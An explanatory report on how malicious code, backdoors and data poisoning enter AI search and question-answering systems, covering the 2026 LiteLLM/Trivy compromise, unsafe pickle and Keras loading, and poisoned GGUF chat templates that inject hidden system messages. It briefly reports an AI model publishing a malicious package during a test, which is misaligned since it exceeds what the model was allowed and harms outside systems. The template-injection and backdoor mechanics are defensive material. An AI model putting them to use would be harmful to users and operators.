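# Malicious code and hidden behaviour in AI ranking and knowledge systems: how they get in, how they are found and how they are removed

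## What is an AI ranking or knowledge system made of, and where can harmful code enter it?

A ranking system puts items in order for a user, such as products in a shop, pages in a search engine or videos in a feed. A knowledge system answers questions from a store of documents or facts. The two often overlap, because a service that answers in prose usually has to search first. Both now rely on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples and only partly from rules a programmer wrote.

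Most organisations don't make all the parts of these systems. They download software libraries and trained networks, rent servers, and collect text and clicks from strangers. Somebody else can put something harmful into any of these parts. GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report from a cyber security centre at Oxford, describes the supply chains behind AI systems, including those in retail, as globally distributed and increasingly opaque.

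An invented online shop that sells kitchen goods can illustrate the parts. Customers use one box to search ("induction kettle") and to ask questions ("will this kettle work on my hob?"). The shop's engineers downloaded an embedding model and a ranking model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people publish trained models. They trained the ranking model further on the shop's own sales data. They also keep a vector index of the catalogue and a knowledge graph of product facts. To write answers, the shop's system sends text through a gateway to language models that outside companies run.

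### From the catalogue to the answer

Programs first collect suppliers' product descriptions, manuals, customer reviews and records of what people click and buy. Much of this data comes from outsiders and can change without warning. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) treats every external data source as something the system depends on, because a supplier can alter its format or content without the change appearing in the shop's own version records.

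The next component is the index. To build it, software cuts long documents into passages, and the embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The vector index stores these lists so that a program can search them quickly. When a customer types a query, the same model turns it into a list q, and the software compares q with each stored list d, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d) / (|q| |d|). The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

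Retrieval picks a small set of candidates or passages from the large store, and the ranker is the model that scores those candidates and puts them in order. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) explains that the work is split because running a large language model over the whole store is slow and takes a lot of computation, so a fast retriever reduces the number of candidates first. It also reports that re-ranking a good top 20 can match or beat re-ranking a top 100.

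*WSDM Cup 2026 Multilingual Retrieval* (2026) gives an example of how many documents each stage of a ranking pipeline handles. BM25, an old and reliable formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, fetches 2,000 candidates. The pipeline then ranks these by embedding similarity and keeps 1,000. Only the top 20 go to Qwen3-Reranker-4B, a language model that receives the query and one document at a time. Each document's score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when choosing between "yes" and "no".

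The ranker only scores the kettles that retrieval returns, so an attacker can make a rival's kettle disappear from the results by targeting retrieval alone. To put their own kettle at the top, they have to get it through every stage.

If the user has asked a question, a language model then writes the answer. It usually does this through retrieval-augmented generation, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology of attacks on AI published by the US standards institute NIST, defines as a model paired with a separate store of information. Software finds the relevant passages and places them in the model's input, so the operator can change the information the system uses without retraining. Attackers can do the same, because a planted passage takes effect as soon as the index includes it.

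The knowledge graph sits beside the vector index and stores facts as links between named things, such as "kettle K, suitable for, induction hob". Retrieval can follow the links to find compatible products, the ranker can use the facts as extra input, and the language model can receive them as text to answer from. In the shop, programs fill the graph from the same manuals and supplier data that go into the index, so one false statement can end up in both.

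The service also logs queries, clicks and ratings, and engineers often feed those logs back into training. Clicks made by a bot may therefore influence later versions of the ranker.

### The layer beneath

All of these steps run on ordinary software. A dependency is a software package that another program needs and usually installs automatically, and it generally has dependencies of its own. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Following the chains of dependencies to the end gives 11,508 packages, which together with the projects contain about 392 million lines of code. The dependencies add nearly four lines that nobody chose for each line in the 48 projects. The stack covers everything from data collection to large-scale training, so the shop would run much less of it,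 but the count omits graphics-card drivers and the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components. The count measures how much code an operator trusts, not how much of that code is harmful.

Model files are the second kind of borrowed material. A model file stores weights, the numbers a neural network learned in training. The shop made its ranker by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. A fine-tuned model keeps much of what the original contained. In some experiments that Vassilev and colleagues cite, this included hidden behaviour that somebody had planted in the original. It is hard to track which models were built from which. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has more than two million models and cites earlier research in which the dependencies between models were often implicit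 and poorly tracked.

Harmful changes can also enter through configuration, which includes settings, prompts, templates, and rules about which model handles which request. A changed routing rule can send customers' queries to a different model without changing any model file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who pairs unchanged weights with an altered wrapper (the code around the model) and altered metadata, then uploads the bundle to a public platform, where users take it for an official release. Common defences such as signed packages and locked dependency versions rarely cover the text files that hold configuration.

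Servers are another part of the system. An inference server holds a model in memory and answers requests over the network, and a gateway passes requests on to several outside providers. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), if an operator leaves such a server open without a login, strangers can use the expensive hardware, steal or tamper with the models and, where a workflow tool allows it, run their own programs. Malicious code in a gateway library is even more dangerous because every request passes through it. In the shop, that would expose every customer question and answer, along with the keys to the paid accounts. Early in 2026, attackers published a tampered release of the widely used gateway library LiteLLM that stole cloud credentials.

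In the conference slides *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues use a diagram to mark eight points where an attacker can interfere between the producer of a software package and its user. These range from an unauthorised change to the source, through a compromised dependency or build process, to a compromised package registry. Their diagram for trained models is almost the same, with training in place of the build and the model hub in place of the registry. In the accompanying paper, *Position* (2025), they add that attackers have already exploited some of these openings. The diagram ends when a user obtains the model, so it leaves out the reviews and clicks that a ranking system keeps taking in long afterwards.

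### Why numbers that do not run can still bring in code

A single layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds another list b and applies a fixed function f, so the output is f(Wx + b). This arithmetic cannot open a file or contact another machine. If somebody alters the weights, the outputs change, and so do a ranker's scores, which can be harmful. But ordinary weights do not execute by themselves, so another program has to read them and do the multiplying.

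*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) separates model files that hold only weights from files that hold everything needed to rebuild the model. With a weights-only file, the user must get the code that defines the network from somewhere else. If that source is untrustworthy, the code may be malicious, so in the researchers' words such formats "merely shift the trust problem". A complete file saves the user this step, but some complete formats store program objects alongside the weights. One of these, the Python file format pickle, can run code while a program loads it.

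Loading a model can mean anything from reading a table of numbers to running a stranger's program, and the engineer may type much the same command in either case. *Trojans in AI models*, a guide from the security company Kaspersky, repeats a warning from the documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, that a TensorFlow model can read and write files, use the network and start other processes. The load command in PyTorch Hub, a loading service for another framework, downloads a repository and executes the model-loading code in it.

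Serving the model creates more ways for harmful code to enter. A chat template, the small program shipped with a language model that formats each conversation, runs before the model receives the text. Model weights don't execute commands themselves, but, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, some applications turn a model's output into a command and execute it without human review.

Engineers often check a download by its file hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash, so a match shows that the shop received the file the publisher listed, but not that the file was safe to begin with. For conventional software, an independent party can sometimes rebuild the program from source and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because small differences in scheduling and rounding add up over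 millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure produce different weights even if nobody has tampered with them. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), lineage (the record of which model or code a component came from) and the AI bill of materials (a machine-readable list of the code, models and data behind a system) both improve transparency, but neither establishes on its own that a component behaves safely.

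### Three kinds of contamination

Malicious code means instructions that a computer executes and that serve an attacker, wherever they are stored. The payload is the part of an attack that does the harm, as opposed to the part that delivers it. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a word or a pattern. Data poisoning means planting examples, documents or user signals so that a system learns or retrieves what the attacker wants. NIST's glossary limits the term to training data, but the wider sense suits a ranking system better because a fake review can be in both the search index and the training set.

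| Kind | Entry point | What it can do to a ranking | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code (runs on the machine) | Packages, model files that carry code, templates, exposed servers | Rewrite scores or swap results; it may also ignore the ranking and steal data or computing time | Clean copies of the software, a rebuilt machine, new passwords and keys |
| Backdoor (learned or built into the model) | A downloaded model, or training on poisoned examples | Raise or bury items when the trigger appears, with normal results otherwise | A replacement model, or retraining from a clean start; fine-tuning alone may leave it in place |
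| Data poisoning (content and user signals) | Reviews, product pages, supplier feeds, clicks | Push items up or down, or put false statements into answers | Deletion of the planted material and a rebuilt index and graph; retraining if a model learned from it |

Poisoned training examples can create a backdoor in a model, and so can harmful code. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, describe attacks that use weaknesses in the software supply chain to inject innocuous-looking code aimed at the model itself. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog from Cambridge, reports a backdoor that comes from the compiler, the tool that translates a model into the form a machine runs. A backdoor can also be added without any training. Kaspersky recounts an experiment in which researchers added a branch to the chain of calculations in YOLO, an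 object detector, so that it ignored people whenever a cup was in the picture.

The distinction matters during clean-up. If a bad package on the shop's training server damaged the ranker last month, deleting the package today leaves the damaged ranker in service. Replacing the ranker does not stop a program still running on the server.

It is hard to say how common each kind is. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) gathered 312,868 security-related posts by developers on Hugging Face and GitHub and studied 753 of them closely. Incompatible dependencies and the unsafe loading of stored objects were among the most frequent problems, while fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect. However, developers post about problems they notice, so the posts would miss a backdoor that nobody has triggered. The posts also cover problems that are usually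 not attacks, such as incompatible dependencies.

Two popular terms each fit more than one category in the table. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that take orders from one operator, usually by fetching them from a command server. The shop's own server might join a botnet, which would be a case of malicious code, or hijacked machines elsewhere might send the shop false clicks, which would be data poisoning and would leave no malicious code on the shop's servers.

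"Rogue algorithm" has no fixed technical meaning, and NIST's glossary has no entry for it. A shop manager who blames a rogue algorithm because one brand of kettle keeps coming first may mean a program on the server that rewrites the scores, a ranker with a backdoor, or a seller who pays for clicks. There may also be no attacker. If engineers update the embedding model and forget to rebuild the index, the service keeps returning plausible but worse results without an error message. An engineer would first want to know which of the code, model, data or settings had changed.

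## How does malicious code arrive through software packages?

The shop's code can change without anyone at the shop editing a line, because much of it comes from a public registry each time an engineer builds the service. For Python, the language of most AI software, that registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index. When an engineer types "pip install" and the name of a package, the installer, pip, downloads that package, then the packages it depends on, then the packages those depend on, until nothing is missing. An engineer who chooses one package can end up installing dozens.

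Each entry on such a list can state which versions are acceptable. If an entry says "LiteLLM, version 1.80 or later", pip normally fetches the newest release that fits. If a new release appears at 10:39, a build that starts at 10:40 gets it, even though the shop's own files haven't changed since the day before. An entry can instead pin the version by naming one exact release, and pip will then fetch only that one.

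Most malicious code on PyPI is in newly created packages, often with names that resemble well-known ones, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The makers of these packages have to wait for somebody to mistype a name or follow bad advice. An attacker who takes over a popular package doesn't have to wait, because thousands of machines will download the next release within minutes. The gateway library LiteLLM, for example, is installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

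### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 began in another project, Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known weaknesses. Many developers run Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test their code and publish each release.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how the attack began. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub, the site where its developers keep their code, and stole a privileged access token, which works much like a password. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers still had access. On 19 March they published a malicious release of Trivy, version 0.69.4.

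The attackers also tampered with older versions of Trivy. A project that runs Trivy through GitHub's automation usually specifies a version tag, a label that can be moved from one state of the code to another. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags of one Trivy component to altered code. Pipelines that had used the same tag for years now ran the attackers' script. It stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so engineers saw the output they expected.

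A build pipeline is a useful target for attackers because it holds the credentials for publishing packages. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe three weaknesses in the pipeline of LiteLLM, the company they run. The pipeline installed the security scanner Trivy without pinning a version, ran all its steps in one shared environment, and kept the publishing credentials there permanently as environment variables, which programs running in that environment could read. Dholakia and Jaff believe a compromised version of Trivy ran during the security scan and gave the attackers those credentials.

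The exact route is less certain than this account suggests. Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, examined logs of LiteLLM's scanning job from 19 to 24 March, and every run he sampled had installed the clean Trivy version 0.69.3. The job could access more than 230 secrets, but he could not show that the malicious Trivy ever ran there. He thought it more likely that a developer or another job had downloaded the malicious version through a different channel. Dholakia and Jaff wrote a few days later with access to the company's own systems, but they also describe only their current understanding.

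The evidence linking the LiteLLM attack to the Trivy attackers is stronger than the evidence for the route they took. The Trivy malware described by Aqua Security and the LiteLLM malware analysed in Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) use the same file name for the archive of stolen data and the same encryption method. Aqua links the Trivy attack to a group called TeamPCP, whose name appears in the malware, but acknowledges that the name could have been planted to mislead investigators.

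Published accounts also disagree about how the bad releases were uploaded. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company CloudSEK said that LiteLLM's poisoned build produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) instead describes attackers who bypassed the build and uploaded directly to PyPI. FutureSearch, a company that uses the library, reports in *LiteLLM Hack* that neither bad release had a matching tag or release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository, which fits the second account better.

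Either way, LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later.

### Code that waits for an import and code that does not

Installing a Python library usually only copies its files to the disk. Python executes the library's code when a program imports it. The malicious code in LiteLLM version 1.82.7 depended on this import. The attackers had placed it in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server, which works as a gateway, so developers who installed 1.82.7 but never loaded the proxy did not run it.

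Version 1.82.8 contained the same addition and also a startup file. Whenever Python starts, it checks the folder of installed packages for .pth files. These normally tell Python where to find other code, but they can also contain a line that Python executes. The malicious code therefore ran in every Python program that used that folder, including programs unrelated to LiteLLM. FutureSearch points out that pip is a Python program, so the payload could run during installation. A build machine that installed 1.82.8 was compromised even if it never started the application.

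An engineer checking whether an application was affected by version 1.82.7 can search it for the import, but for 1.82.8 it's enough to know that the package was installed when Python started.

The startup file also led to the attack's discovery. Engineers at FutureSearch, which published its first analysis as *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), had not installed LiteLLM themselves. A plugin in their code editor had pulled it in as a dependency of a dependency. The malicious file launched a second Python process to do its work, but that process read the same file and launched another, and so on until the machine crashed. Without this mistake by the attackers, the theft would have been much harder to notice.

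The payload collected environment variables, keys for logging in to other servers, cloud credentials and database passwords from the machine, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Datadog Security Labs found that the payload also installed a background program that kept contacting a command server and ran whatever the attackers placed there. If the payload found suitable credentials for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of servers, it tried to spread to the other servers in the group.

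The attackers then tried to suppress the public warning. Proulx reports that someone using a LiteLLM founder's hijacked GitHub account closed the warning about an hour after a researcher posted it. Of its 334 comments, 293 were generic thanks from spam accounts.

### How long, and how many

LiteLLM said the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes, and many later accounts repeat that figure. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25. PyPI, which blocked the releases, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is the most credible, because under the shorter timelines it would have blocked the releases before the first public warning, which Proulx records at 11:48. PyPI also says it received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which would be shortly before noon.

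The download counts differ because they cover different periods. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in 46 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 in 152 minutes. LiteLLM usually gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or some 258,000 in 152 minutes, so the malicious versions made up a little under half of the expected total. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of all installs were unpinned and took the latest release.

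These download counts don't measure the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package many times a day and some machines hold nothing worth stealing. Figures for the affected organisations need even more care. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data in August and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. But SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) analysed 2,188 organisations in data from the campaign and found that 95 per cent of them appeared there before 24 March. The malicious LiteLLM releases did not exist then, so most of that exposure must have come from Trivy or another earlier stage. SOCRadar also warns that a match in the data means potential exposure and doesn't show that anybody used the stolen credentials.

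### Why pinned installations escaped

An installation pinned to LiteLLM 1.82.6 stayed on that version throughout the attack. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs, was unaffected because its makers had pinned its dependencies.

Most other projects had not. FutureSearch examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency and sorted them by the LiteLLM versions they specified.

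| Version of LiteLLM requested | Packages | Could pip choose a bad release? |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 (12%) | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 (59%) | Yes |
| A maximum too high to exclude the bad releases | 383 (16%) | Yes |
| A maximum low enough to exclude them | 74 (3%) | No |
| One exact safe version | 209 (9%) | No |

In all, 88 per cent allowed a bad release. Library authors tend to keep version requirements loose because pip can't install two packages together if each requires a different exact version of LiteLLM.

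The shop can leave that room in its requirements and still control what it installs by using a lock file. This lists the exact version of every package in the finished application, including those installed because other packages need them, along with a hash of each file. pip will not install a file whose hash differs. PyPI warns that a plain list of installed versions, which many developers use for this purpose, lacks the hashes and gives weaker protection. A lock file covers only the application it belongs to. If the shop published its own library with a loose requirement for LiteLLM, people installing that library would still get the newest LiteLLM release.

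Specifying a software component by its version tag does not protect developers if attackers can move the tag to different code, as they did with Trivy. Aqua Security now tells users to specify the full commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code and cannot be redirected.

A pinned package doesn't receive security repairs until somebody changes the pin, and that person may change it while a malicious release is available. PyPI therefore also suggests a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore releases younger than, for example, three days. This would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases, because PyPI blocked them the same day. But a cooldown works only if somebody else finds the problem during the wait, and one of the people who found the LiteLLM problem in March was an engineer whose tools had fetched the newest version.

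Publishers can make stolen credentials less useful to a thief. PyPI's traditional upload tokens stay valid for a long time, so a thief can use one weeks later from any computer. With trusted publishing, PyPI accepts releases from a build process that the project has registered in advance, using tokens that expire quickly. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the March attack, because the attackers would have had to control the build process, not just steal a token.

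Trusted publishing would probably stop a direct upload with a stolen token, but it checks only where a release came from, not whether its code is harmless. LiteLLM adopted it after March, and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that in October 2026 attackers used stolen developer accounts to send another malicious release through the improved pipeline.

### Other ways in

Attackers had used related methods on AI software for years. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. It had the same name as a dependency that the PyTorch project kept in its own registry, and people installing PyTorch's test builds received the malicious one. In December 2024 attackers compromised the releases of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition library. PyPI later analysed the attack.

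Such campaigns can spread from one project to the next because stolen credentials may include keys for publishing other packages. Three days after the LiteLLM releases, malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services, appeared on PyPI. Datadog Security Labs found the same encryption key in both attacks.

Other attackers choose their targets by profession. The "Hades" packages of 2026 targeted bioinformatics and AI developers, whose machines may store cloud keys and research data and have access to expensive computing. An engineer at the shop who tries an unfamiliar AI package on a work laptop could expose the shop in the same way, even if the package never becomes part of the service.

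In 2026, malicious add-ons also appeared in ClawHub, a registry for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. An add-on can contain code, as a Python package does, but it can also contain written instructions. An agent that follows them may run commands with whatever access its owner has granted. Pinning helps little here, because it keeps the same release in place even if that release was malicious from the start.

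In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package during a test, and that the package had then run on outside systems. The model used the same kind of public registry that a human attacker would use.

### What an infected gateway could do in the shop

If the shop had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 on its gateway server, the malicious code would have run with the gateway's permissions. It could have read the keys to the shop's AI accounts and, if they were on the same machine, the cloud credentials and the password to the product database. Prashant Kumar of the security company Forcepoint, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), says the particular danger of an attack on a gateway is that one theft gives access to several AI providers at once.

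Investigators observed credential theft in March. Datadog Security Labs and FutureSearch also describe the background program and the attempts to spread, but neither reports code that altered prompts, answers or rankings.

Malicious code in the gateway could have deleted a retrieved passage praising a rival's kettle before the language model received it, or added a recommendation to the finished answer. The language model would still have worked normally, so an engineer who tested it directly would have found nothing wrong.

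Whether the code could change the order of search results depends on how the service is set up. If the ranker runs on a separate server and its scores never pass through the gateway, the infected library can't alter them in transit. If the ranker shares a Python installation with the gateway, the startup file also runs inside the ranker's process, where code could change a score after the model has computed it. For example, if the ranker gives one kettle 0.81 and another 0.78, adding 0.05 to the second puts it first without changing the model's weights or their hash.

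The attackers could also have made such a change later by sending new code to the background program, which ran whatever they supplied. Or they could have used the stolen database password to edit the product data from their own computer. This would have worked even after the shop deleted LiteLLM, as long as the password was still valid.

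## How can a downloaded model file carry malicious code?

A lock file controls which packages the shop installs, but it usually doesn't cover the models. The shop's embedding model and ranker came from a model hub, and the risk of loading them depends largely on the file format. Some formats let a publisher's code run while the model loads. Others can let it run when the model produces output, or only store it until a person or another program starts it.

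Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that may hold the weights, settings, a chat template, Python scripts and a description page called a model card. The owner can change any of these later without renaming the model.

### Pickle files

Python's developers designed pickle to save almost any Python object, so a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object as well as its data. The program that opens the file follows those instructions in order. Some of them name a Python function and call it with values stored in the file. A legitimate model file uses such an instruction to call the function that turns stored bytes back into a table of weights, but an attacker's file can name a function that starts other programs.

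The code runs while the file is loading, before the model produces any output, and has the permissions of whoever opened the file. The user may notice nothing, because the file's remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model. Even if loading fails with an error, the malicious code may already have run.

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository that appeared to offer LoRA weights, which are a small add-on that adjusts a larger model. When Ali loaded the files in a controlled environment, they ran system commands, read sensitive files, collected environment variables and contacted outside servers. The hub had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. The repository's name included the word "test", so its purpose isn't clear.

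On 27 March 2026, somebody uploaded a file posing as Qwen2, a well-known language model. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the file opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker type commands on it. A researcher reported the file three days later, and it was gone soon afterwards.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs announced "nullifAI", the best-known case of malicious code in pickle files. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that it involved two models, though some later web pages present it as a mass campaign. Both models contained a reverse shell and had apparently been on the hub for more than eight months, but PyTorch's default loading function couldn't open them. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept for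 a new attack method. Researchers at the security company JFrog, who had found similar models, were more concerned, because a working reverse shell can do harm, which researchers usually avoid in their own test uploads.

PyTorch has since made pickle files safer to open. From version 2.6, released in January 2025, its load command by default accepts only weights and a short list of approved functions. An engineer can switch this restriction off, and some older model files won't load otherwise.

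### Code that the user agrees to run

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, contains the code that defines common network designs. For a new design, the publisher can put Python files in the repository, and Transformers will download and run them if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting.

This code also runs during loading, and parts of it run again each time the model computes an answer. A permission request warns the user, but it looks the same whether the model comes from an honest laboratory or an attacker. Many legitimate models need this permission, so model cards often include the setting that grants it in the example code that engineers copy. In an automated service, the setting is already in the program, so nobody is asked.

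Permission applies to whatever code the repository contains at the time of download. If the shop's engineer reads the Python files on Monday and the repository's owner replaces them on Tuesday, a server that starts on Wednesday may run code that nobody at the shop has read. The engineer can prevent this by specifying the full commit hash, as with the Trivy component.

### Functions inside TensorFlow and Keras files

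A TensorFlow model file can store the network's whole sequence of calculations as well as its weights. Most of the steps multiply and add numbers, but an attacker can include operations that read and write files, which TensorFlow's documentation warns about. These operations usually run when the model computes an answer, although some preparatory steps run when the file is loaded. The model's predictions can remain correct, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

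An attacker has less freedom here than with pickle because the file can only call operations that TensorFlow provides. The attacker may still be able to run their own code by writing a file to a folder whose contents the machine later executes, as with the startup file in the LiteLLM attack.

Files for Keras, a library for building neural networks, can carry code more directly. A model's author can add their own Python function to a network as a "Lambda layer", and some Keras files store that function in compiled form. Keras restores the function when it loads the file and runs it when data passes through the layer, which can happen while Keras is still rebuilding the model.

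Current versions of Keras block functions stored in a model file unless the user turns off safe mode. The error message explains how to get past the block. Until a fix in 2025, Keras did not apply safe mode to models in its older H5 format, so an engineer could leave it on and still run a function written by a stranger.

### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that people could share model weights without sharing programs. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor (a table of weights) with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, and the weights come after it. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so there is nothing for the loader to execute.

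An attacker also can't hide a program at the end of the file, because the loader rejects any file that its listed tensors don't fill exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

But this protection covers only the weights file. A repository with safetensors weights can still contain a malicious chat template or Python script, and an engineer who turns on "trust_remote_code" runs the repository's code whatever format the weights are in. Some repositories also offer the same model as both safetensors and pickle, so the engineer has to make sure the loading program uses the safetensors copy.

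Safetensors also can't detect harmful weights. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 experiment in which researchers hid malware in the low bits of a network's weights, where changes hardly affect the output. A safetensors file with these changes would still be valid. The hidden program would do nothing until another program extracted it. Weights can also contain a learned backdoor, which doesn't need a program.

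### Chat templates

Many people who run language models on their own computers use GGUF, a format that stores the weights, the settings and usually a chat template in one file. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio open these files. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* found that nearly all GGUF models include some kind of template.

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. The template assembles that text and marks which parts come from the user and which from the system message, where the service operator puts standing instructions.

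Publishers write templates in a language called Jinja, and what a template can do depends on the software that runs it. JFrog shows that, without a sandbox (a restricted environment that blocks access to the rest of the machine), a template can run system commands as soon as the model loads. The user would see nothing unusual. Düzgün notes that this attack doesn't work in runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, because their template engines don't give an attacker a way to reach Python.

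A sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding text, since templates normally do that. An attacker can write a template that inserts an extra system message when the user's message contains a particular phrase. Developers train models to follow system messages closely, so the model tends to obey it. The inserted text never appears in the chat window and the weights are the same as in the clean version, so the user could notice only that some answers were odd.

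Pillar Security, an AI security company, demonstrated such templates in July 2025. It also found that a hub page can display a clean template while the downloaded GGUF file contains a different one, so reading the page isn't a reliable check.

Pillar Security later reported experiments with 18 models and four inference engines, the programs that run models. The researchers wrote templates to make a model give wrong facts or include a web link of the attacker's choice. When a question contained the trigger, average factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent, and the links appeared more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality on questions without the trigger.

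These results come from laboratory tests with templates the researchers designed for the purpose, so they don't show how often such attacks happen. They do show that an attacker doesn't need access to a model's training. The attack also worked across different engines, as one would expect when they build the same text from the same template.

An operator can also use a template defensively. Across seven models, combining a template that separated user text more strictly with a safety-oriented system prompt improved the refusal of jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules) by an average of 12.5 per cent.

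In the shop, a poisoned template could affect the ranking as well as the written answers. Suppose the ranker, like Qwen3-Reranker-4B, scores each product by the probability of "yes". The template could add an instruction to answer "yes" when it detects one brand's name. That brand's kettles would rise in the results, and an engineer who checked only the model's weights would find no change. None of the real attacks reported so far did this.

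### The trojan behind the weights

Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, wrote the first known account of poisoned templates in real attacks on Hugging Face. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub, of which 226,310 had GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The scan found five malicious models from two accounts.

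That is about one repository in 650,000. The figure counts only malicious GGUF models that were online on a single day, so it excludes pickle attacks and everything the hub had already removed.

An account called Mir2k owned two of the five. Its models hid a complete Windows program, 11.47 megabytes in size, at the end of the GGUF file. A GGUF file begins with a header, the metadata (including the template) and a list of tensors, and the weights come after these. If the weights section starts at byte S, and tensor i starts oᵢ bytes into that section and is nᵢ bytes long, then the model ends at byte

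E = S + max(oᵢ + nᵢ).

Runtimes don't read anything after E or warn the user that something is there. A model with nine billion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up at least 4.5 gigabytes, so the hidden program would add about 0.25 per cent to the download.

The program was a trojan, malware hidden inside something that looks harmless. But its bytes could do nothing unless a program read them, and the models' templates were clean when Mir2k first uploaded them. The attacker replaced both templates on 26 November, and Faisal reports two rewrites about nine hours apart. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the first version looked for the model in a fixed place in the Downloads folder, while its replacement searched the user's whole profile.

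The new template added a system message, written in French, that instructed the model to begin every answer with a particular command for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If a user copied the command into PowerShell and ran it, it would find the model file on the disk, copy the trojan out and launch it.

The attack needed a person to run the command. Downloading the model file, loading it and chatting with the model were all harmless to the computer, as *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* also points out. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* wrongly says the malware runs once an application reads the new template.

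This attack was also visible, unlike most of the others, because every answer began with a line of code, even when the user had asked for a soup recipe. But a user who had asked for help with a Windows problem might well have taken the code for part of the answer.

Once started, the trojan, which Düzgün calls "ollie", gave the attacker extensive control. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), it could steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, though not those protected by Chrome's newer encryption, and it targeted two cryptocurrency wallets. It could also record keystrokes, the clipboard, the screen and the webcam, and it mined the cryptocurrency Monero while the computer was idle. A scheduled task restarted it every ten minutes. Ending its process crashed Windows because the trojan had marked itself as critical to the system.

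Ollie was a Windows program, so a shop that runs its models on Linux servers would have been at risk mainly through an engineer's Windows laptop.

### How many people, and when

Düzgün's headline gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but according to the text this is the number of downloads, which had reached 2,428 by 27 November. ThreatRoundup lists 1,488 and 458 downloads for the two Mir2k models and 482 for the three models from the other account together. Faisal cites a later check that found 2,807. One person may download a model several times, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan without the template that would have triggered it. KIberblick reports that the number of infected computers is unknown.

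Mir2k probably uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November, the dates given by KIberblick and Faisal. HeadTopics, relaying the Japanese news site Gigazine, gives 14 and 16 November, but ThreatRoundup's detailed summary of Düzgün's report says that the account created all 14 of its repositories on 22 November. Twelve of them were empty and had the names of models that people expected to come out soon.

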